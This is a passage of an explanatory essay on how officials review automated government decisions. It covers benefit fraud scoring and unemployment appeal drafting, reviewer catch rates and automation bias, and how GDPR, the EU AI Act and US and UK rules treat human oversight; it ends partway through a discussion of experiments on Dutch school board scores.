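# Human Review of Automated Government Decisions: Legal Compliance and Error Correction

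## How governments automate decisions and where the reviewer sits

Government agencies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which families a child protection worker visits, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail and who gets a visa. Many of these systems leave the final decision to an official. The software produces an output (a score, flag, recommendation or draft), and the official examines the case and can change the result before it takes effect. This is usually called human-in-the-loop review. An official overrides the output by deciding differently from it, rightly or wrongly.

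Agencies mostly turn to software because they have more cases than their staff can handle. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 600,000 pending benefit claims in July 2026, four in five of them still at the evidence-gathering stage, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. American states also have a financial motive, because they now face federal penalties if their food-benefit programmes (SNAP) make too many payment errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for mistakes. Human-run offices are a poor baseline for judging such systems, since nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 rested on a wrong human decision or went out without proper notice, according to *The Spectrum of AI Integration*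 (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024).

People want government decisions to be both consistent and attentive to the individual. The 41 policies surveyed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) rely on software for consistency and on an official for judgement about the individual and protection against the software's mistakes. The official's involvement also matters legally, because many statutes restrict only decisions in which no human took part. Whether the official finds the mistakes depends first on where in the process that person works.

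### One claim, three places for a person

A hypothetical warehouse worker in an American state resigns to look after her sick father and applies for unemployment benefit. An adjudicator must determine whether she earned enough to qualify and whether she left her job through no fault of her own. Martin and colleagues note that this can include leaving to care for a sick relative. Software may read her scanned documents, check the claim for signs of fraud and propose a decision. If the agency refuses her claim, she can appeal.

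A person may come in early, to act on a case that software has selected. In the best documented example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for fraud risk when new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, ask for an advance on their first payment. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department began this work in 2021 and was still using the tool in April 2026. According to DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, high-risk requests go to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines them. The employee sees no score and is not told that the model sent the case. The department also mixes in control-group cases, so being sent for review does not in itself indicate fraud.

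That design is careful, but it covers only part of the risk because DWP approves some other requests automatically. The employee can correct a wrong flag on an honest claimant, with a median delay of one day, but a fraudulent request that the model passed may never reach an employee unless another control or the control sample catches it.

In October 2026 the department told MPs that it does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with its use of the advances model only if checking a request before payment does not count as a fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department has also confirmed a trial of another model, which helps choose existing claims for review while staff make the decisions. The Administrative Fairness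 Lab, a research group critical of the plan, says that only 21 per cent of such reviews find a payment error.

Later in the process, an official may have to approve an output that already amounts to a decision. Nevada's employment agency has added a tool bought from Google to its unemployment appeals. The agency holds the hearing by video and transcribes it. The software then compares the transcript with relevant cases and state and federal law and recommends a decision, which a referee verifies, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). If the reviewer disagrees, the agency revises the document and investigates what happened, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI*.

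The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* puts the software's ruling at five minutes and the human check at another 10 to 30, compared with 10 minutes to several hours for a referee working alone. The tool may therefore save no time on simple appeals. It saves time on complicated ones, where half an hour of checking replaces hours of work on the file, but those are presumably the cases where mistakes are hardest to find.

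The last point at which a person can review a case is when someone complains after the decision. For the warehouse worker, this may be the first time anyone asks her why she resigned. Under Nevada's older procedure, a referee hears evidence and testimony from all sides and writes the decision within 30 days. But appeals correct only what people contest, and a claimant whom the agency has overpaid has little reason to complain. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that a Nevada district court "cannot substitute its own judgment" for the referee's. A mistake of fact in a draft that the referee signs could therefore well stand. An appeal is not human-in-the-loop review in the strict sense, because the decision has already taken effect. Green likewise reserves "human oversight" for judgement at the moment the software renders a specific prediction or decision.

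### What the software produces

The reviewer's job also depends on the type of software. A fixed-rule system applies conditions that programmers wrote down, such as refusing a claim if earnings in the base period fall below a threshold. The same facts always give the same result, and a reviewer with the rule and the facts can redo the calculation by hand.

To produce a statistical risk score, developers give a program thousands of old files with known outcomes. The program finds the combinations of characteristics that went with each outcome, then assigns a new case a probability. DWP's advances model, for example, was trained on the outcomes of earlier advances and uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests classed as high risk go to an employee, who has no calculation in the ordinary sense to redo.

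Language models, the technology behind chatbots, write text and can summarise a medical file or draft a ruling with reasons, as in Nevada. The draft reads like a colleague's work, but it can get a date or legal citation wrong or leave out something relevant. Research cited by Fordham IPLJ in October 2024 found that between 17 and 33 per cent of such models' answers were incorrect or misleading. Models have improved since, and Nevada's own tests are more relevant here. The contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, and the agency delayed the launch because accuracy was lower than it wanted.

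Martin and colleagues rank the possible uses of automation by their probable influence on the outcome, from text recognition at the low end, through flags and preliminary decisions, to full automation. They argue that scrutiny should increase with that influence. This seems right in general, but they place summaries near the harmless end, which is open to doubt. An inspector general's report of April 2026, which FedScoop describes, found 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters at the VA that omitted findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. An official who relies on such a summary may never learn that the favourable evidence exists.

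### Four kinds of error, and what one file can reveal

The warehouse worker's claim can go wrong in four ways, and her file would give a reviewer a different chance with each.

The input data may be wrong. An employer may report the wrong wages, or a scanner may misread a payslip, and the software then calculates correctly from a false figure. Reviewers can catch this if the file holds the original document and they compare it with the figure, but not if their screen shows only the figures used in the calculation. Nevada's tool had a related fault in testing. It failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal.

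The prediction may be wrong, so that an honest claimant is flagged for fraud or a dishonest one is not. Identity papers and bank records in the file may satisfy the reviewer that a claimant is genuine, but they cannot show whether the model is sound. If a sound model gives a thousand people a 30 per cent risk of fraud, about 700 of them will be honest, so one honest person among them is not evidence against the model. Where a score forecasts a future event, such as a defendant's failure to appear in court, the file cannot contain the outcome.

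The rule may misstate the law. Suppose programmers coded every resignation as disqualifying, although the statute excepts people who leave to care for a relative. The file of a worker who left for that reason would look in order, with accurate data and a result that follows from the rule. A reviewer could find the mistake from that one file, but only by knowing the statute and thinking to check the rule against it. Officials who use the software every day may well have learnt the rule from it. A draft that cites its legal basis is easier to check. Nevada's tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law in tests, and the testers noticed. The agency's director says his staff have fixed that fault and the missing documents.

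Finally, the software may have no record of a circumstance that matters. Even when the rule is right, the form may offer only a box marked "resigned" and no place to explain why. Green gives this as a main reason for wanting a person involved, since algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to novel or marginal circumstances. The person can help only if they can learn the missing fact, through a letter in the file, a telephone call or a hearing. An official who sees only the fields the software used will probably reach the same result.

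An employee reviewing one case cannot see bias that appears only across thousands of cases. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared groups over a year of scored requests. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials refused the flagged requests of both groups at an equivalent rate. The model also flagged some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, and those flags were less often correct. DWP decided to retrain the model because of both patterns.

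The aggregate figures also have gaps. The department could measure only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. It did not examine race or disability. The assessment counts a flag as correct whenever an official refuses the payment, so if the officials and the model were biased against the same groups, the flags would look accurate.

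### Counting what a reviewer adds

Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs and 5 per cent of them, 500, are wrong. Three rates describe what a reviewer does with them:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong decision.
- The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes.

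Reviewer A corrects 200 of the 500 wrong outputs (40 per cent) but introduces errors into 190 of the 9,500 correct ones (2 per cent), for a total of 390 changes. Reviewer B also changes 390 outputs, all of which had been wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 200 | 390 |
| Correct outputs spoilt | 190 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 390 | 390 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
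| Catch rate | 40% | 78% |
| Errors left | 490 | 110 |

Reviewer A's review of 10,000 cases reduced the agency's errors by a net ten, while Reviewer B removed more than three quarters of the errors. Both have the same override rate, so publishing only that rate would not show the difference.

The condition for review to reduce errors follows directly. Write *e* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false override rate. Review removes a share *e* × *c* of errors and adds a share (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it helps only if

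*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In the example, 0.05 × *c* has to exceed 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.019, so the catch rate *c* has to exceed 38 per cent. Reviewer A's catch rate is only just above that.

The condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. At an error share of 10 per cent, the most that Nevada's contract allows, a reviewer who wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct outputs needs to catch only 18 per cent of the wrong ones to offset the errors they introduce. At an error share of 1 per cent, the same reviewer would introduce more errors than they corrected even if they caught every wrong output, because in 10,000 outputs they would correct 100 and wrongly change 198. With very accurate software, a reviewer therefore has to change very few correct outputs and still notice the rare wrong one.

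Some errors do more harm than others, which the example ignores. An overpayment costs the treasury money that it may recover, while a wrongful denial can leave a family unable to pay rent. If an overpayment counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful denial as three, and Reviewer A corrected 200 overpayments but introduced 190 wrongful denials, the review would have prevented 200 units of harm and caused 570. With the two kinds of error swapped, it would have prevented 600 units and caused 190.

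All these calculations also require knowing which outputs were wrong. To determine that, the agency compares each output with a reference decision, which it treats as correct when counting errors. Nevada's tests use the judgement of state workers, while DWP's flags are compared with the decision of the same employee who reviewed the case.

### Automation bias

Reviewer A's 40 per cent is an invented figure. Research on how well people supervise machines began in factories and cockpits, well before benefit offices had automated systems.

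*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a conceptual paper about the operators of industrial plants, draws on studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who only monitor also lose the ability to do the work themselves, and the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge's most serious objection was that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator and then asks the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task". The half-hour limit may not apply to a caseworker, who has more time than a plant operator and can stop to read, but the points about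 logs and skill apply rather well to an official who signs drafts all day.

Psychologists later called one part of this problem automation bias. It means either following a wrong output despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). Suppose the warehouse worker's file contains a letter from her father's doctor. An official would commit an error of commission by reading the letter and signing the draft refusal anyway, or an error of omission by overlooking the letter because the draft does not mention it.

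*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment most closely tied to the term "automation bias", and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account. Eighty students worked through a simple flight simulation in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. They had 100 events to respond to over eight trials. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always right.

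Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Knowing that the aid made mistakes did not protect the students, who underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94.

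The abstract of the 1999 article reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but this was true only of the events that the aid missed. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid improved the total but made people worse at noticing its failures, and agencies appoint reviewers to notice such failures. The participants were also students with ten seconds to react to a gauge. An official has minutes or hours, but nothing in a benefit file is always right, as the gauges were.

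The obvious remedies had mixed results in the same line of research. In an experiment on two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that a second person did not reduce errors of omission or commission, and that training people about automation bias reduced only errors of commission. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and an agency cannot simply order people to feel accountable. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault of attitude, when several mechanisms can produce the same missed error, and because it leads managers to choose training, which may not address the cause.

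## What the law asks of the reviewer, and why agencies build review to satisfy it

Compliance with most laws on automated decisions depends on whether a person took part. Under some, it also depends on whether that person had the authority and knowledge to change the result. None of the main laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an agency can comply without finding out whether its reviewers notice mistakes, and it has several reasons to do no more than comply.

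### European law on solely automated decisions

Many of these laws are modelled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, quoted the exceptions. A decision may be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.

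A benefit agency will usually need an authorising law, since claimants have no contract with it and cannot freely refuse consent. Claimants can demand less as a result. Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision only when the decision rests on contract or consent. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures", which that law must specify. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, extends the three safeguards to every case and adds an explanation of the decision, but a recital guides interpretation and does not itself create rights.

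Elsewhere, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and under Recital 71 organisations that profile people should minimise the risk of errors. An agency could address both without counting how many wrong outputs its officials let through.

Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an official sign whatever the software produces. The national data protection authorities tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which say that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data,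 including anything the person concerned has added. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* notes that an organisation whose staff rubber-stamp automated profiles remains bound by Article 22.

An agency can prove a reviewer's authority with a job description and competence with a training certificate, but it is harder to prove that the reviewer really assessed the file, so regulators have looked at how reviewers behave. Green reports that both the Working Party and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that if officials agree with the software too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. The concern is sensible, but the rate of agreement doesn't show whether officials assessed the files. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. A perfect reviewer changes those 100 and agrees with the software 99 per cent of the time. A reviewer who reverses 5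 per cent of outputs at random looks more independent, but on average corrects 5 mistakes and spoils 495 correct decisions.

The CJEU's case concerned a different way of avoiding Article 22. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and the broad method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and it maintained that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case worried about a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

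The CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that any other reading would risk circumvention of Article 22. The court also noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* considers particularly significant for the judgment.

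So Article 22 can still cover the software's contribution when a person makes the final decision. It is uncertain how far this helps benefit claimants. An agency that computes a risk score for its own officials already holds all the information a claimant could ask for, so the gap that troubled the German court does not arise. The CJEU's test also concerns how heavily the lender relied on the score, which does not show whether the score was right.

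### Newer rules, from the AI Act to the American states

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about the reviewer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

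Awareness did little to protect the students in Skitka's flight simulation. Article 15 of the Act does require developers to declare how accurate a system is, but that figure covers only the software, before any reviewer has looked at a case.

No agency has to comply with Article 14 yet. An EU regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in migration and access to essential services, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Public authorities may have longer for high-risk systems already in use, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030.

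The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025, puts the regulators' idea into statute. A decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. But the Act also allows organisations to take most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person, hear representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matter in disability benefits. For other decisions, a British agency has less reason than a German one to add a token signature, because it may automate them fully anyway.

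Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. The 2021 version, which Green quotes, requires specific points for human intervention in decisions with a likely "high" or "very high" impact, and a human must make the final decision. The directive has also required departments to monitor their systems' outcomes. This comes closer than the GDPR to requiring a result, although a department can monitor outcomes without separating the reviewer's contribution from the software's.

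In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or access to government services. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Because the definition depends on how much the output counts in the decision, an agency should not be able to avoid these requirements by having an employee sign off on the output. This makes the memorandum better designed than Article 22 on this point. But it does not require any test of whether reviewers catch errors, and it binds only federal agencies, while states run unemployment insurance and food benefits.

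Some states have their own rules. Washington requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition, as Green notes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building frameworks that combine inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. Spatola calls this real progress but warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment".

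The American rule most directly about errors is much older than these. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, the Supreme Court held that the procedure the Constitution requires depends partly on the "risk of an erroneous deprivation" of a person's interest. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that an agency cannot know this risk unless it measures how its officials and software perform, so the Constitution already implies a duty to evaluate. They accept that nobody has made the duty explicit and propose doing so through litigation, federal rules, legislation or procurement contracts.

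### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green's survey covers a wider range of such rules, as they stood before 2022. He searched for recent or proposed laws on AI and privacy and followed up academic and news references. He also collected manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial kinds of American tool: risk scores for criminal defendants and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores child protection referrals in Pennsylvania. He then coded each document by the principle of human oversight it emphasised most. His counts by type of document are as follows.

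| Approach | Laws, passed or proposed | Policy guidance | Documents on the two tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stress the official's discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 10 | 41 |

Twenty of the 23 laws take the least demanding approach. Calls for meaningful input come mostly from guidance, which usually has less legal force. The 14 documents that stress discretion are a less reliable sign of what governments generally do, because ten of them concern tools that Green chose because they were controversial.

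The seven documents that call for meaningful input do not define it precisely. Green finds that they expect a reviewer to be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the software. He doubts this is enough, because officials in high-stakes settings usually already have the power to override and, in his reading of the experimental evidence, mostly use that power badly.

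Green also makes a political argument that if reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring a reviewer makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), about a commercial program called COMPAS that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence is useless because it cannot improve sentencing. He adds that if the court doubted COMPAS's accuracy, leaving judges free to ignore the score did not make it more accurate.

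Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the tool. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the way the police had used it, as did the police chief. He called the investigative work "sloppy" and disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose and supplied the tool. In a milder case, the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when the public objected.

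These cases show courts and officials using human review as a justification, as Green describes. They do not establish that agencies would have adopted fewer bad tools without it, because Green makes no comparison with places that lack such rules. An agency that could not appeal to human review might have bought the same tool and run it unreviewed. Green proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence for a tool and for its review before adopting it, which would also address that possibility.

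### Why compliance can stop at a signature

A European benefit agency that lets software issue refusals needs a law that authorises this and provides safeguards. It must also tell claimants that the process is automated and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. If the software only drafts the refusals and an official signs each one, the agency can argue that none of these requirements applies. Regulators would disagree if the official signed without properly reviewing the case, but they would first have to find out how the official works. An authorising law may take years to pass, while a signature takes a few seconds, so Green is probably right that Article 22 creates an incentive for superficial review.

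The GDPR expressly requires the agency to be able to show that it complies. The agency can easily document that an official was involved, because the case system automatically records who approved each decision and when. It is much harder to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because the agency has to pay experienced staff to decide a sample of cases again, and the result may be embarrassing. A manager who has a complete log of approvals, and no legal duty to produce anything else, has little reason to commission such a study.

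Speed targets affect the official more directly. The longest time reported for a check with Nevada's appeals tool is half an hour. At that pace, a referee who agrees with every draft can finish 16 appeals in an eight-hour day. If the referee rejects one draft and spends three hours on that appeal, the total falls to 11. Some agencies add to the work of overriding by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval each time. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives busy officials another reason to agree.

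Spatola argues that in such conditions relying on the software becomes "both socially and cognitively rational", and that people get worse at detecting errors as they get used to it. His article is an opinion piece that gives no figures for this, but the incentive is clear from the arithmetic. Agency-level penalties may reinforce it. According to Ho and colleagues, the federal government penalizes states for payment errors in food benefits but has no equivalent penalty for states with persistently high rates of improper denial. A reviewer in such a state has more support from superiors for questioning a doubtful payment than a doubtful refusal.

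When a wrong decision is discovered, the file contains the reviewing official's name, and the agency can reply that a trained employee with full authority considered the case. This is often formally true, but the agency also decided how many minutes the employee had and what appeared on the screen.

None of this requires bad faith, and some agencies do more than have an official sign off. DWP keeps the risk score from the employees who check advances, and Nevada delayed its tool because it was not accurate enough. But the agencies chose to take these steps, and an agency that took neither could have pointed to the same human decision at the end.

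### Merit staffing: a rule about who decides

American benefit programmes have an older rule requiring human decision-makers, which arose for reasons unrelated to software. In the 1930s some states filled their unemployment offices through political patronage, and reports of weeks-long payment delays followed. Congress responded in 1939 by requiring states to appoint staff on merit, both to attract competent people and to protect the service from turnover after elections. A similar rule for food benefits was introduced in 1977.

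Federal guidance on what this means for software is contradictory, as Ho and colleagues show. In a January 2021 letter, the Department of Labor reserved several tasks for merit staff, including advising claimants on their eligibility, analysing facts to determine it, and making the determination. The letter also prohibited automated determinations of fraud or overpayment. A strict reading rules out even a tool that analyses the evidence for an adjudicator. Yet the department's 2012 handbook allows automated determinations on limited issues, such as whether a claimant is available for work, provided that the facts "lead to only one conclusion".

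For food benefits, the regulation allows only merit staff to interview applicants and certify them as eligible. A study commissioned by the federal food agency took this to mean that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, though the regulation does not use those words. Software may "stage the case" by collecting and arranging the information, and the worker then completes the case. According to the agency's summary of the study, workers keep the same number of tasks but may spend less time on each.

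These staffing rules conflict with payment deadlines. States are expected to make 87 per cent of first unemployment payments within two or three weeks, depending on the state. Early in the pandemic, new claims rose to between 11 and 33 times their previous level. Minnesota officials calculated that they would have needed about 4,000 staff under the federal funding model, but they had about 1,500. Training an adjudicator takes at least six to eight weeks, and experienced staff have to leave their own cases to do it. Nationally, the share of first payments made within three weeks fell from roughly 90 per cent to nearly 50 per cent.

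A state in that position could obey the staffing rule and miss the deadline, or automate and risk breaking the staffing rule. Ho and colleagues report that many chose to automate. If a person signs off at the end, the state can claim to have met both requirements, and Wisconsin and Nevada both emphasise that a person reviews each recommendation before the agency issues a decision. Under this compromise, the reviewer receives a nearly finished case and works under the time pressure that led the state to buy the software.

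Ho and colleagues regard review only at this point as a façade of individual due process. It comes too late to correct flaws in the tool's design, and it relieves the agency of pressure to buy tools that its staff can understand. They propose that merit staff help design and test the software, monitor its errors and decide the difficult cases themselves. This seems a better use of expertise, but their legal argument for it is strained. They would treat the facts as leading to "only one conclusion" wherever an evaluation shows that staff with software make fewer errors than staff alone. A lower average error rate is a good reason to use the software, but it does not show that the facts of a particular worker's resignation lead to only one conclusion, as the handbook requires.

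### What review is for besides accuracy

The merit rule was partly meant to keep politics out of benefit offices, and counting wrong decisions would not show whether it did. Defenders of human review can make a serious case that such counts also don't measure whether review achieves its purposes other than correcting errors.

Some decisions have no single correct answer. Suppose the law lets the warehouse worker keep her benefit if she had "good cause" to resign. Whether her father's illness was good cause, given that a brother lived nearby and she might have asked for leave, is partly a judgement about what people owe their families. Two careful adjudicators could disagree. The reference decision needed to calculate a catch rate would then be a third person's opinion, and the proper question is who has the authority to make the judgement. Green, despite his criticism, cites the philosophical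 argument that justice in the individual case requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context.

A hearing also has value even when it doesn't change the result. Courts hear defendants who are plainly guilty, and this is not generally seen as a waste. The worker who explains her situation to an official takes part in the decision, and if she loses, she knows that someone with power over the outcome considered what she said. Recital 71 reflects this concern by including the chance to express a view and obtain an explanation. Studies that Green cites found that people regard decisions by algorithms as less fair and find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm.

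The case for human review also rests on reasons and answerability. An official who must give reasons has to connect the law to the facts, and the claimant can use those reasons in an appeal. A superior, a court or a legislature can question a named official. This is part of what makes it legitimate for one person to make a decision that could leave another unable to pay the rent.

Some objections apply regardless of the reviewer's skill. Delay is also an indignity, and about a tenth of initial unemployment applicants at the start of the pandemic waited more than 70 days for their first payment. Green himself cites an argument against a general right to a human decision. In most human-in-the-loop review, the official reads a file without holding a hearing, and the claimant may not know that an official is involved.

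Review serves these purposes less well if the reviewer cannot tell a wrong output from a right one. Being heard means that what a person says could change the result. If the worker describes her father's illness and the official does not recognise that it defeats the draft refusal, she has hardly been heard, although her statement may still help her on appeal. The reasons also lose part of their value, because an official who signs a draft without being able to judge it is passing on reasons the software generated, and these may not explain why the official agreed.

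Someone is still formally answerable for the decision, because there is a name on the letter. But as Green complains, that person could not have prevented the mistake. It would be better to question the head of the agency, who chose the software and the staffing, and holding the head to account does not require a reviewer on each case.

The test may be too severe in one respect, since an official who cannot catch one kind of error can be good at catching another. Someone who cannot check a fraud score may still understand immediately why a woman quit her job to nurse her father. The defence therefore works best for reviewers who meet or telephone the claimant and have real discretion over matters outside the software's data. It gives little support to an official who approves drafts from a screen. Accuracy still matters under this defence, because the value of a hearing depends on the listener's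 ability to recognise a decisive fact.

### How British courts could treat automation bias

In judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not normally whether it reached the best answer. British courts already have doctrines for officials who fail to use their own judgement. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) considers how these doctrines might apply to automation bias, although no court had used them that way at the time.

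Suppose a British official refuses a claim like the warehouse worker's by following the software's draft, without weighing a doctor's letter in the file. The claimant could argue that the official failed to take account of a relevant consideration, though Kazim and Tomlinson caution that this doctrine has a limited scope. She could also argue that the official made too little effort to learn the facts, breaching the duty of inquiry that the courts recognised in *Tameside* (1976). If the official had used a fraud score to decide whether she was eligible, which the score was not designed to determine, she could complain of an irrelevant consideration or an error of fact.

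She might also argue that the official had fettered their discretion, meaning that they had let something else make a decision the law entrusted to them. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender* (1970), in which a planning minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on good farmland unless the agriculture minister agreed. The court quashed the refusal because the wrong minister had in effect decided. An official who always follows the software does something similar, and it would be no defence that the software was usually right. This rule comes closer than any other legal rule on human review to protecting the official's own judgement for its own sake.

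Automation bias can be hard to prove. If the decision ignored the doctor's letter in the file, the claimant can show this from her own papers, and the court need not ask whether automation bias was the cause. Proof is harder if she complains that officials refuse everyone whom the software flags as high risk, because officials seldom admit that they simply follow the computer, and the habit may develop gradually across a whole office without anyone noticing. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the evidence to come from administrative data on how often officials depart from the software's prompts. The government would have to collect that data in enough detail and publish it, which they describe as "far from a given". Even with the data, a judge would need to know how many of the flags were right.

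## Experiments on whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

Researchers can choose the outputs used in an experiment, so they can know how many were right. Courts and regulators rarely know this about a working system. Yet some of the best-known experiments measure how far people follow software compared with something else, such as a human expert or no advice, rather than the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch.

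### Risk scores and the Dutch school boards

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, describes experiments that Green and Chen ran in 2019 on risk scores like those American courts use. Members of the public read the details of arrests and predicted the risk that each defendant would offend again, some with an algorithm's score and some without. Participants followed the score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Researchers call this selective adherence, which means following an output more readily when it fits one's beliefs or stereotypes. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants did not significantly change their predictions after seeing a score, even if they had learnt that it was very accurate.

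Alon-Barkat and Busuioc saw two weaknesses in this work. It compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without any advice, so it could not show whether people were responding to the software itself or would respond to a number from any expert. It also gave participants no evidence that contradicted the score, so it did not test whether they would ignore such evidence. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021 to address both problems.

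Participants acted as members of a school board that had three teachers on a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half read that an algorithm produced the scores, and half that consultants did. All read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The table shows the share who followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

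| Date and participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020, 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020, 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021, 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

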